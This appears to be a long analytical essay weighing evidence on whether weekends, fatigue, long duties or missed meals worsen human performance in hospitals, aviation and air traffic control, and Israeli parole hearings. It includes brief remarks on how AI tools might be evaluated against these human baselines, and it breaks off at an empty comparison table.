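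In 2015, Freemantle, Ray and colleagues, including NHS England's medical director, published new national figures in *Increased mortality associated with weekend hospital admission*. According to Godlee's *What to do about the “weekend effect”*, the risk of death was 10% higher for patients admitted on a Saturday and 15% higher for those admitted on a Sunday. That year the health secretary suggested that weekend care was causing 11,000 unnecessary deaths, although Freemantle's team had warned against assuming that the deaths were avoidable. The government blamed a shortage of doctors at weekends and wanted to change doctors' contracts. The dispute led junior doctors to strike in 2016, according to Ranji's *The Weekend Effect* (2017).

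The BMJ's *Three views on the “weekend effect”* (2015) notes a smaller rise in risk for patients admitted on Fridays and Mondays. Thin staffing, the government's explanation, could account for the Friday rise, because those patients spend their first days in hospital over the weekend. It is harder to see how thin staffing would explain the Monday rise.

The largest summary of the evidence is *Magnitude and modifiers of the weekend effect in hospital admissions* (Chen, Armoiry and colleagues, 2019), which covers 68 studies and more than 640 million admissions. It found that the odds of death were 16% higher for weekend admissions (odds ratio 1.16, 95% credible interval 1.10 to 1.23). The increase was 11% for emergencies and 70% for planned admissions, though the figure for planned admissions had a range of 8% to 152%. Hospitals plan few admissions for the weekend, and some of those may be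 patients whose treatment has become urgent.

A sample this large makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out confounding. Most of the studies used administrative records, which give a patient's age and diagnosis but not how ill the patient was on arrival. When Chen and colleagues looked only at the four studies that had measured this, the estimated increase was only 5%, with a range from 10% lower to 22% higher. They rated the quality of the evidence on whether weekend care is worse as "very low".

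### Fewer patients, and sicker ones

Much of the detailed evidence from England comes from one research programme, High-intensity Specialist-Led Acute Care (HiSLAC), which public funders set up to study the seven-day policy. Many of the same researchers worked on the meta-analysis, the staffing study and the two studies described next, so these four studies are not independent of one another.

*Sicker patients account for the weekend mortality effect among adult emergency admissions* (Sun, Girling and colleagues, 2018) analysed 163,128 emergency admissions to a large Birmingham hospital between 2012 and 2015. The emergency department saw about as many patients on an average weekend day (273) as on an average weekday (271), but the hospital admitted 91 emergency patients a day at weekends, compared with 120 on weekdays. Most of the difference arose because family doctors and outpatient clinics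 sent in fewer patients at weekends, about 10 a day compared with 32 on weekdays.

A hospital that admits fewer mildly ill patients will have a higher death rate even if its care stays the same. In Birmingham, the published totals work out at 5.1 deaths among patients admitted on an average weekend day and 6.0 among those admitted on an average weekday. The death rate was still higher for weekend admissions, at 5.6% compared with 5.0%, because 29 fewer patients were admitted on an average weekend day. If the 29 additional weekday patients had a 3% risk of dying, they would account for the whole difference in death rates.

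The intensive care figures show the same thing. Doctors moved about as many patients a day to intensive care within 24 hours of admission at weekends (3.8) as on weekdays (3.6), but these patients made up 4.2% of weekend admissions and 3.0% of weekday admissions.

Sun and colleagues then adjusted for how ill each patient was, using the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. They had scores for 90% of admissions.

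| Adjustment | Odds ratio, patients with a score | Odds ratio, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Age, diagnosis, other illnesses and similar factors | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Early warning score only | 1.02 | not available |
| Both (for all patients, using severity groups) | 1.04 | 1.08 |

Among patients with a score, adjusting for the usual factors made no difference, but adjusting for vital signs reduced the odds ratio from 1.07 to 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.08). This is compatible with no weekend effect. It also suggests that national studies cannot remove the confounding by adjusting for age and diagnosis alone.

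Researchers outside the programme have reached similar conclusions. Sun and colleagues cite a study of 48,774 admissions to four community hospitals, in which adjusting for the same score lowered the odds ratio from 1.10 to 0.99. Ranji describes an analysis of more than three million emergency admissions in England, in which patients who came by ambulance accounted for most of the extra weekend deaths.

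The reason weekend patients are sicker is less clear. Family doctors' surgeries are mostly shut at weekends, so people with milder problems may wait until Monday. *Is the UK government right that seven day working in hospitals would save 6000 lives a year?* suggests that some weekend emergency patients have been "clinging on for several days" at home or in residential care. Some are dying and would have stayed at home if nurses had been available to look after them there.

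### The patients without scores

The Birmingham result is weaker than the study's title implies. The odds ratio for all patients was 1.13 before any adjustment, and leaving out patients without a score lowered it to 1.07, a bigger drop than adjusting for vital signs produced. When Sun and colleagues included everyone and adjusted for severity as well as they could, the ratio was still 1.08 (1.02 to 1.14), so more than half of the original excess remained.

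Many scores were missing only because the intensive care unit still recorded vital signs on paper, so patients who went straight there had no electronic score. These very ill patients made up about 35% of the unscored group at weekends and 17% on weekdays, which raised the weekend death rate in that group.

The anomaly is among the 12,908 unscored patients who did not go to intensive care. Of these, 4.4% died after a weekend admission and 2.4% after a weekday one, an odds ratio of 1.88. This group made up only about one in twenty weekend patients but accounted for roughly 41 of the 241 weekend deaths above the number predicted from the weekday rate. Sun and colleagues suggest that some were dying patients whom staff did not want to disturb with measurements. More of the weekday patients went home the same day, so many of them may have had minor problems. Both explanations are plausible, but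 neither has direct evidence, and staff who were too busy to take a patient's blood pressure could have produced the same pattern.

Adjusting for vital signs could also hide some poor care. Sun and colleagues used the first full set of measurements in the 24 hours after admission, and about a quarter of patients had none within four hours. If a patient got worse while waiting for treatment and was measured only afterwards, the adjustment would count the effect of the delay as part of the original illness.

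### Looking for the errors themselves

A more direct approach is to read patients' notes and count the mistakes. Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2020) did this in *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*. They randomly chose 200 records from each of 20 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. Half of the 4,000 patients were admitted at the weekend. Half of the records were from 2012–13, before the seven-day policy, and the rest were from 2016–17. Seventy-nine experienced doctors read the notes for up to the first week of each stay.

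The reviewers found 803 errors in the weekend records and 815 in the weekday ones. After adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, the error rate was 4% lower at weekends, though the data are compatible with anything from 14% lower to 7% higher. Harm from errors was about as common in both groups, and staff recorded vital signs more completely at weekends. Sicker patients give doctors more opportunities to make mistakes, so similar error rates could mean that weekend care was slightly better.

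This is the best evidence against the claim that weekend care is worse, but it has weaknesses. The reviewers could see the dates, because they had to judge whether a specialist had seen the patient in time. Reviewers who expected bad weekend care might have looked harder for mistakes at weekends, and reviewers who sympathised with stretched colleagues might have been more forgiving. We don't know whether the reviews were biased, or in which direction.

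Agreement between reviewers was also very poor. Bion and colleagues had two doctors separately read each of 800 records. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the doctors' error counts scored 0.026 for all errors and 0.003 for errors of assessment, investigation or diagnosis. Averaging over many records improves reliability. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so 50 reviews with r = 0.026 give about 0.57. Bion and colleagues describe their reliability for comparing trusts as 0.8 to 0.9, which is about right for their overall ratings of care but too high for their error counts.

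Unreliable reviews can hide a real difference. Suppose that half of the errors the reviewers recorded were not real, and that these false errors were equally common all week. If weekend doctors truly made 20% more errors, the reviewers would have found only 10% more. On the same assumption, the study's upper limit of 7% would correspond to a true increase of 14%. In the study's favour, the same reviewers found 22% fewer errors in the later period than in the earlier one, so they could detect a change of that size. However, they could also see the year, which may have influenced their judgments.

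Bion and colleagues compared nine categories of error and found that one, resuscitation errors, was more common at weekends. These errors were 2.61 times as frequent (1.15 to 5.91), but reviewers found only 38 of them across all the reviews, including the second readings. With nine comparisons, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Dismissing the result entirely would still be unwise, because a shortage of staff for resuscitation could quickly kill someone.

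The study also left out patients admitted for surgery, and reviewers saw the radiologists' reports but not the scans. If a radiologist missed a bleed on a Sunday and nobody noticed later, the record would show no error. The study therefore does not contradict the finding that neuroradiologists at one American hospital made more errors at weekends. NIHR, the public body that funded the research, says in a summary that the study "disproves" the belief that emergency hospital care is poorer at weekends. That is too strong, but the study makes a large increase in errors at weekends unlikely for medical emergencies in England.

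### Did more consultants mean fewer deaths?

If a lack of specialists caused the extra deaths, hospitals with the fewest specialists at weekends should have the largest weekend effect. Aldridge and colleagues tested this by asking specialists at 115 trusts how long they had spent with emergency patients on one Sunday and one Wednesday in June 2014. Patients admitted on the Sunday received about half as much specialist time as those admitted on the Wednesday (a median of 48%). But trusts with a larger shortfall did not tend to have a larger weekend effect (the correlation was −0.042, on a scale from −1 to 1).

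The test was limited because only 45% of the specialists replied and one Sunday may not represent a year. No trust gave its patients as much specialist time on the Sunday as on the Wednesday, and nine in ten gave less than 70% as much, so the test mostly compared poorly staffed weekends with very poorly staffed ones. The test also left out nurses, junior doctors and access to scans.

*Increasing specialist intensity at weekends to improve outcomes for patients* (Bion, Aldridge and Beet, 2021) reports that over the next few years, specialist time per patient on Sundays rose from 48% to 55% of the Wednesday level, partly because Wednesdays got busier. The weekend effect did not change. The paper suggests that weekend patients already get the urgent care they need, and that the extra specialist time on weekdays goes to less urgent work such as refining treatment.

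There is a hint that staffing affects the quality of care, even if it doesn't affect deaths. In the study of 4,000 records, trusts with a larger weekend shortfall in specialists tended to have a larger weekend shortfall in quality (r = −0.433). The correlation was based on only 20 trusts and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

### Where weekend care may be worse

The strongest recent figures supporting a weekend effect come from *The Weekend Effect on In-Hospital Mortality* (Hrubá, Žigová and colleagues, 2025), which covers 45,955 admissions to an internal medicine department in Bratislava, Slovakia. The death rate was 15.6% for weekend admissions and 10.5% for weekday ones. After adjustment for age, sex, length of stay and readmission, the odds ratio was 1.31 (1.22 to 1.41).

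However, Hrubá and colleagues had no measure of how ill patients were and could not tell planned admissions from emergencies. The department takes planned patients from all over the country, and most of them probably arrive on weekdays. It admitted about half as many people on an average weekend day as on an average weekday, but the number who later died was only a quarter lower. The Birmingham data had the same pattern, but less extreme. Sicker weekend patients could explain most of the Slovak gap, but the data cannot confirm this.

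*The weekend effect in internal medicine admissions* (Feigin, Feigin and Bronstein, 2026) found almost no effect, with similarly basic adjustment, in 155,713 admissions to a large hospital in Tel Aviv, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday. The death rate was 8.5% for weekend admissions and 8% for weekday admissions, and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.03 (0.99 to 1.08). The exception was patients with cancer or blood disorders (odds ratio 1.42), mainly those with a severe shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. This may be a real problem with weekend care for these patients, or one chance result among several subgroups.

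Surgery offers a better test, because hospitals choose the date of most operations in advance. *Postoperative Outcomes Following Preweekend Surgery* (Ranganathan, Riveros and colleagues, 2025) compared 429,691 Ontario patients who had one of 25 common operations just before or just after a weekend. Those who had surgery before the weekend spent their first days of recovery on a weekend ward. Within 30 days, 8.49% of them had died, had a complication or returned to hospital, compared with 8.13% of those who had surgery after the weekend (odds ratio 1.05, 1.02 to 1.08). The difference is about one patient in every 280.

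The patients in the two groups were very similar, but the surgeons operating before the weekend had less experience, with a median of 14 years in practice against 17 for those operating after it. The gap in outcomes narrowed when Ranganathan and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, so some of it may reflect who was operating rather than what happened on the ward. But surgeons may also save their easier cases for Fridays, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. An earlier Ontario study of planned surgery found no difference in deaths between Friday and Monday operations.

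For urgent operations, by contrast, outcomes at first appeared slightly better before the weekend. But some of the patients who had surgery after the weekend had been waiting since the weekend or earlier. When Ranganathan and colleagues excluded those who had waited two days or more, outcomes were again worse before the weekend. This suggests that postponing an urgent operation until Monday may itself be harmful.

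Delays are also the best evidence of poor weekend care in other emergencies. *Making sense of the evidence for the “weekend effect”* reports that English stroke patients admitted at the weekend were less likely to get a brain scan on the day of admission and less likely to get clot-dissolving drugs. Sicker patients should need more tests, so case mix is a poor explanation. Marang-van de Mheen and Vincent cite a study of serious heart attacks in which slower treatment explained the extra deaths among patients who arrived out of hours.

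The timing of deaths can also help separate the causes. Ranji describes a study that followed patients for a week after a weekend admission. Those with heart attacks and similar conditions had a higher risk of death for the first 48 hours only, which fits care improving when the full staff returns on Monday. Patients with complications of cancer had a higher risk all week, which suggests they were sicker from the start.

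### What an AI system could change

The weekend death rate cannot serve as a human baseline, because it does not measure human error. A 16% higher risk of death among weekend patients does not mean that weekend doctors are 16% worse, or that replacing tired doctors with software would prevent the extra deaths. The patients would be just as sick, and software could not make family doctors open on Saturdays or provide nursing for someone dying at home.

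A diagnostic program could still easily get the credit for such changes. Suppose the Birmingham hospital installed one for weekends, and in the same month local family doctors began to work on Saturdays and Sundays. If they referred 29 more patients a day with a 3% risk of dying, the hospital's weekend death rate would fall from 5.6% to 5.0%. The gap between weekend and weekday death rates would disappear just after the program was installed, even if it had not prevented any deaths. Adjusting for age and diagnosis might not reveal this, since it made no difference to the results for the Birmingham patients who had scores.

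A program could also prevent many errors and have almost no visible effect on the death rate. Bion's reviewers found at least one error in 996 records, but they found harm from an error in only 103 patients, most of whom presumably survived. A hospital would have to count errors or delays directly to find out whether the program helps.

Where delays cause deaths, the benefit of AI depends on the cause of the delay. A program that detects a stroke on a scan within seconds could save time if the scan would otherwise wait for a radiologist, but not if the patient is still waiting to be scanned.

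## How much does fatigue affect pilots and air traffic controllers?

Airline pilots probably make more serious errors between midnight and 6 a.m., and they seem to have more accidents near the end of long shifts, though both estimates are based on few events. American air traffic controllers have often worked night shifts after about three hours' sleep, but how many errors this causes is unclear. In both jobs, other people and systems catch many of the mistakes, so one tired person's error rate is a poor measure of a flight's safety.

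### How aviation measures fatigue

Accidents per departure are a better measure of risk than accidents per hour flown. According to the National Research Council's *The Effects of Commuting on Pilot Fatigue* (2011), most of the risk on an airline flight comes during take-off and landing. A 1,000-mile flight is therefore about as dangerous as a 500-mile one. Accident reports may understate fatigue. *Are pilots at risk of accidents due to fatigue?* (Goode, 2003) suggests that American investigators rarely blamed pilots' schedules because no test can show that a pilot was tired.

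Flight-data recordings let airlines find some of the errors that never lead to an accident, even if pilots don't report them. Software flags any flight that exceeded preset limits. However, the recordings don't show why a pilot exceeded a limit, and the software misses bad decisions that kept the flight within the limits.

Some researchers give pilots the reaction test used in sleep laboratories, once before the flight and again at the start of the descent. In one study reviewed in *Sleep, time, and space*, the median response speed fell from 4.27 to 4.00 per second, meaning reaction times rose from about 234 to 250 milliseconds. Pilots who landed between 2 and 6 p.m. reacted faster than those who landed earlier in the day. But it is hard to tell from a 16-millisecond delay whether a pilot would misjudge an approach.

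Confidential reports can reveal causes that no recorder captures, but only if people are willing to file them. Goode cites 227 reports of fatigue incidents related to schedules that American pilots sent to NASA between 1994 and 1998, or about 45 a year. Anonymous surveys suggest that fatigue is much more common than these reports indicate. *Organizational Risk Factors for Aircrew Health* describes a survey of 1,234 Brazilian pilots, 57.8% of whom said they had fallen asleep unintentionally while flying. All of them belonged to one pilots' association, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Pilots also have reasons not to report fatigue. In a survey by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), about a third of pilots said they had taken themselves off duty because of fatigue in the past year, and most of these felt that it had left a bad impression with management.

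### Errors by time of day

In *Relationship between Brazilian airline pilot errors and time of day* (2008), de Mello, Esteves and colleagues analysed recordings from 155,327 hours of flying by 515 captains and 472 copilots at one airline between April and September 2005. They counted only the most serious class of event, in which a crew exceeded the company's operating limits or failed to follow an established procedure, and found 1,065. Compared with the morning, the error rate was 4% higher in the afternoon, 5% higher in the evening and 46% higher between midnight and 6 a.m.

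The raw counts would give the opposite impression, because only 7% of the airline's flights were after midnight. The published ratios imply roughly the following figures, assuming each period's share of flying hours matched its share of flights.

| Period | Share of flights | Serious events | Events per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. to noon | 35% | 352 | 6.5 |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 32% | 335 | 6.7 |
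| 6 p.m. to midnight | 26% | 275 | 6.8 |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 7% | 103 | 9.5 |

The early morning had the highest rate of events but less than a third as many events as the later morning, and its rate is the least certain of the four. If the events are independent, a simple calculation puts it between 1.2 and 1.8 times the later morning rate. An airline with a tenth as much flying would have had about ten events after midnight and a range of 0.7 to 2.9, which is too wide to show whether its pilots were worse or better at night.

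The result also depends on whether events are counted per flying hour or per flight. If overnight flights were longer than average and took up 10% of the flying hours, their 103 events would come to about 6.6 per 1,000 hours, the same as in the morning. Errors per flight would still be higher at night, and that is the better comparison if most of the danger comes near the ground. The recording system used Greenwich time, which is three hours ahead of São Paulo, and de Mello and colleagues do not say whether they converted it. If they did not, their "early morning" ran from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. local time.

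A later Brazilian study, *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores*, found that aircrew's ratings of their own sleepiness followed much the same daily pattern as de Mello's error rates. Fatigue could therefore explain the pattern in errors, but with only four periods to compare, so could many other things that vary over the day.

Figures without exposure data are harder to use. *Fatigue in Aviation* reports that more than half of the US Air Force's fatigue-related mishaps happened between 1 and 7 a.m. That looks like a large excess for a quarter of the day, and it would be even larger if the Air Force flew little at those hours. But investigators may be more likely to blame fatigue for a mishap at 4 a.m. than at noon.

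### Accidents late in a long duty

Goode, an economist at the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), studied the length of duty rather than the time of day. The study covered 55 airline accidents between 1978 and 1999 that involved human factors and had a record of the pilots' previous 72 hours. Goode compared them with captains' schedules at ten airlines for one month of 1999. If the risk were the same in every hour of duty, each hour's share of the accidents would match its share of the total hours worked.

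| Hour of duty | Accidents | Expected at constant risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | 15 | 19.0 | 0.79 |
| 4th to 6th | 15 | 17.9 | 0.84 |
| 7th to 9th | 14 | 12.6 | 1.11 |
| 10th to 12th | 8 | 4.9 | 1.65 |
| 13th or later | 3 | 0.5 | 5.62 |

The last ratio is large, but it is based on only three accidents, so the true value could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 16. Those three accidents also account for about three-quarters of the test statistic behind Goode's claim that the result is highly significant. It is safer to combine the last two rows, which together give 11 accidents in the tenth hour of duty or later, about twice the 5.4 expected.

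Even that may be too high, because nine of the ten airlines' figures were planned schedules, whereas the accidents happened during the hours pilots actually worked. Delays push duties past their planned end, so pilots probably spent more time in the thirteenth hour than the schedules show. If the true share of hours was 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of 5.62 would halve. Storms also cause both delays and accidents, which could make long duties look more dangerous than they are. Goode acknowledges that comparing one month of schedules with two decades of accidents is a weakness, but thinks working patterns changed little over the period.

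Long duties also tend to end at hours when pilots would normally be asleep. A pilot who starts at noon begins the thirteenth hour at midnight, so the table doesn't separate the effect of time on duty from the effect of the body clock.

### Duty limits, fatigue management and naps

When Goode wrote, American rules limited domestic airline pilots to 30 hours of flying in any seven days and 1,000 hours in a year. They did not limit duty time, which includes time on the ground. Goode concluded that a duty limit would reduce accidents but could be expensive for airlines. Passenger airlines must now follow stricter rules, called Part 117, which do limit duty time.

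Fixed limits on hours don't account for differences in sleep, and two pilots with the same hours may have slept very differently. Fatigue risk management is meant to address this by continuously monitoring tiredness through staff reports, schedules and performance data, and changing the schedules that cause problems. Many airlines' scheduling programs also include mathematical models that use crews' likely sleep and body clocks to predict how tired they will be, according to the FAA's *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (2024). The FAA lets an airline with an approved system depart from the standard limits on hours. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) notes that parts of these systems are associated with better safety figures, but that few studies have tested whole systems.

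Another approach is to let pilots sleep during the flight. *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX* (Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues, 1994) describes a NASA experiment that tested this on regular flights across the Pacific. The researchers randomly assigned 21 volunteer pilots either to take a planned 40-minute rest in their seats or to work as usual. The aircraft had crews of three, so two pilots were always flying. Each rest ended at least an hour before the descent, and the pilot then had 20 minutes to wake up fully.

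Rosekind and colleagues report that the 12 pilots in the rest group slept on 93% of their opportunities, for an average of 25.8 minutes. They were more alert and did better on reaction tests than the nine pilots who were supposed to stay awake, and the benefit lasted through the descent and landing. Four of those nine fell asleep anyway during the comparison period. The nap did not reduce the sleep debt that most of the pilots built up over the trip, and the experiment was too small to show whether naps prevent accidents.

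European rules now allow a similar practice, called controlled rest, with a crew of two. One pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Hilditch and colleagues (2020) found that pilots at one long-haul airline did this on 46% of 239 flights.

### Controllers on the "rattler"

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, and the United States has about 13,000 of them at 313 facilities. For decades, many have worked the 2-2-1, or "rattler", a schedule of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a midnight shift. On the fourth day a controller might finish the morning shift at 3 p.m. and start the midnight shift at 11 p.m. In return, controllers get about 80 hours off afterwards.

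Those eight hours include the journey home and back, and they fall when the body clock makes sleep difficult. In a 2012 NASA study described in the FAA's report, controllers slept an average of 3.25 hours before the midnight shift and 5.39 hours before morning shifts that began before 8 a.m. In the previous year, 61% of all controllers had caught themselves about to doze off on duty, as had 70% of those who regularly worked midnight shifts. About 18% had been involved in an operational event, and 56% of these thought that fatigue had contributed. Controllers made this judgment themselves, and they may find fatigue easier to accept as an explanation than carelessness.

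Some of the FAA's earlier studies found that controllers performed about as well on the rattler as on other schedules, or better. But those schedules were also tiring, and one consisted of five night shifts in a row.

In December 2023, after newspaper reports of exhausted controllers and near-collisions, the FAA asked three sleep scientists to review the problem. One was Mark Rosekind, who had led the NASA nap experiment. The panel examined work records for more than 10,000 controllers and found that in January 2024, 69% of midnight shifts began on the same day the controller had finished a day shift. Most of these quick returns were within the rules, and over the first ten weeks of the year, 99.6% of them followed at least eight hours off.

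In extreme cases, one controller apparently had 50 minutes between two eight-hour shifts, and another worked 70 days in a row. The panel cautioned that the records needed checking and did not include the reasons for these exceptions. It identified 58 opportunities for improvement, and the most urgent included replacing the 2-2-1 schedule and allowing more time off between shifts.

The head of the FAA responded in April 2024 by requiring at least ten hours off before any shift and twelve before a midnight shift, effective within 90 days (FAA, 2024). The FAA then agreed with the controllers' union to add twelve hours off after midnight shifts and to limit consecutive overtime. According to the National Academies, the new rest periods applied at all operational facilities from January 2025, and joint working groups were to recommend ways to eliminate the 2-2-1 schedule in 2026. The twelve-hour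 rule already forbids finishing one shift at 3 p.m. and starting the next at 11 p.m.

The FAA may find its fatigue rules harder to enforce than to write. When it checked published schedules for 2024, it found more than 4,000 violations of those rules, and the software that most facilities use does little to prevent them. The panel found that the equivalent of only one and a half full-time employees ran fatigue risk management for the whole air traffic system.

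The effect of controllers' fatigue on safety is harder to determine. The National Academies report that controllers played a part in only 0.8% of fatal American crashes between 1990 and 2012. In 2023, aircraft handled by high-altitude control centres came too close together 8.59 times per million operations, 17% less often than before the pandemic. Both figures count failures of the whole system, in which a pilot or another controller may notice a mistake in time, so they aren't evidence that tired controllers perform well. The FAA has also kept its detailed analyses in-house, so outside researchers have been unable to work out how staffing, fatigue and safety are related.

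### One pilot at the controls

To reduce the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights, aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly the cruise, the long middle part of the journey, while the other sleeps. More automation would support the pilot who is awake. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

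*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on earlier research, a survey of European pilots and two flight simulator experiments. It assumes that each pilot would fly alone for up to two and a half hours while the other rested, more than three times the maximum for controlled rest. In one of the experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Several pilots believed that they had briefly fallen asleep, and they also reported being bored. Giving one pilot more sleep may therefore make it harder for the other to stay awake.

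The sleeping pilot could not take over immediately in an emergency, because people think less clearly just after waking (sleep inertia). Earlier research suggests allowing up to 35 minutes for this to pass. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before being unable to act. Rutten and colleagues doubt that a pilot who had been asleep could do this in time.

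Only some of the simulator results counted against the proposal. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just returned from a rest. However, the pilot who had rested was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part.

A pilot flying alone also has nobody to notice errors. In one simulated medical emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to and corrected the choice only after the second pilot came back and they reviewed it together. Software could check some predictable tasks, such as whether the pilot has followed a procedure, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could replace a second pilot's check of every decision.

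They also found no reliable replacement for a colleague who notices that a pilot is ill. In a 1971 simulation, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to detect subtle incapacitation. Eye trackers can detect drooping eyelids, but they may fail in poor light or if the pilot wears sunglasses. A member of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might arrive too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

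Rutten and colleagues concluded that it is not currently possible to show that flying the cruise with one pilot is as safe as with two. They did not show that it is more dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well the planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details. The report does not bind EASA, but the agency paused its work on the proposal in June 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* adds that EASA will reconsider only after manufacturers have developed and tested "smart cockpit" systems that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide a backup.

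### Comparing a machine with a crew

The study compared the proposal with today's two-pilot crews, working under existing duty limits. A comparison with one tired pilot would have made the automation look much better, but airlines do not normally leave a flight to one tired pilot. Even with two pilots, only one is awake during controlled rest, and many pilots in the European survey said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so.

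Fatigue can increase the errors that get past a crew much more than the errors one pilot makes, because it also weakens the crew's checking. In an invented example, a rested pilot makes 10 slips in every 1,000 tasks and a rested colleague catches nine, so one gets through. At 4 a.m. the pilot makes 15 slips and the colleague, also tired, catches only 70% of them, so 4.5 get through. The pilot makes 50% more slips, but 4.5 times as many go uncaught.

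Now suppose an automated system makes five uncorrected errors in every 1,000 tasks. That is a third as many as the tired pilot would make alone, but slightly more than the tired crew makes and five times as many as the rested crew makes. For an airline deciding whether to remove a pilot from the cockpit, the relevant comparison is between the system and a crew working with its checks and rest rules.

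## Do tired or hungry judges decide cases differently?

Israeli parole judges probably grant fewer requests the longer they go without a break, but the decline is much smaller than the study that made it famous reported. There is only weak evidence that judges become harsher after losing sleep or on hot days. Courts mostly sit during the day, so this research is more about long stretches of work and missed sleep than about night work. Judges' errors are harder to count than radiologists' because a harsher ruling is not necessarily wrong.

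### The parole study

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Each judge sat on a parole board with a criminologist and a social worker, who gave advice. Nearly four-fifths of the cases were requests for parole. The rest were requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment, for example by removing a tracking device.

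A judge heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch, which divided the day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the meal. Each of the eight judges was more likely to grant a request at the beginning of a session than at the end.

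Danziger and colleagues suggest that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving a prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings did take more work, lasting 7.4 minutes on average compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written decisions were nearly twice as long. The number of cases a judge had already heard predicted the rulings better than the time that had passed, but the two rise together and are hard to separate. Since the judges ate during every break, it is impossible to tell from the data whether food or rest made the difference.

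An "unfavourable" ruling was often only a delay. The published percentages work out to the judges granting about 36% of requests, refusing 33% and postponing 31%, on average for about a month. So some prisoners whose cases came up just before lunch had their requests delayed by about a month rather than refused.

The pattern remained after adjustment for the severity of the crime, time served, earlier prison terms and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. But those adjustments would not be enough if prisoners with weaker cases tended to go last for some other reason.

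### Prisoners without lawyers

According to Danziger and colleagues, the order of cases depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings, so they could not pick a good moment.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this in a published reply the same year. They interviewed three lawyers, a parole judge and five officials, and learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's own data, these prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. This would be the same kind of confounding as sicker patients arriving at weekends.

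The objection is sound, but the order of represented and unrepresented prisoners could not alone explain a drop as large as the one in the study. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners, who succeeded 35% of the time, and ended with only unrepresented ones, who succeeded 15% of the time, the success rate would fall by 20 percentage points. The study found a drop of about 65 points. Differences between prisons, or between good and bad lawyers, would have to account for much of the rest.

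Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend persisted after they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer. However, Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the trend was still as large.

### Stopping before a long case

Glöckner proposed another explanation, in which the judge is not biased. In a computer simulation, an ideal judge decided 10,000 randomly ordered cases, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. As in the real data, favourable rulings took longer. The judge worked in 60-minute sessions and could roughly tell how long the next case would take. If the case seemed likely to overrun the session, the judge took a break and heard it first in the next session.

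Near the end of a session, this judge mostly hears short cases, and short cases are mostly refusals. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Among the cases that fit, the favourable share is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13,

or 13% instead of 36%. The long cases that the judge puts off are more often favourable, which raises the success rate at the start of the next session. The resulting graph looks much like the one from the Israeli boards, although the simulated judge decides every case correctly.

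The weak point of Glöckner's simulation is its assumption that judges can foresee how long a case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about a case until a clerk presented it. Glöckner replies that judges might have been able to guess from the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer. The effect disappeared when the simulated judge had no foresight and stopped once the time ran out.

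The drop in favourable rulings returned in a weaker form, at about 15 percentage points, when Glöckner left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had, and made each ruling slightly resemble the one before. A case that runs past the time limit is likely to be a long, favourable one, so leaving out the last cases removes more favourable rulings than unfavourable ones.

Glöckner estimates that session planning could explain between 15 and 45 percentage points of the original drop. Planning does not explain why the judges were so lenient first thing in the morning, since they were unlikely to hold a case over from the previous day. The simulated success rate also started at about 45%, well below the real 65%.

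Glöckner also argues that the effect is too large to be caused by mental depletion. A fall from 65% to 5% means that a prisoner's odds of success dropped by a factor of 35, but when 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect close to zero. This is a good reason to doubt that depletion was the cause, though hunger or a bad mood could still have played a part.

### New data from the same parole boards

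Researchers can test some of these objections with a newer dataset. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected more rulings from the same setting, made in 2005, 2006 and 2008, and found a similar but weaker pattern.

| | Danziger and colleagues | Meier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
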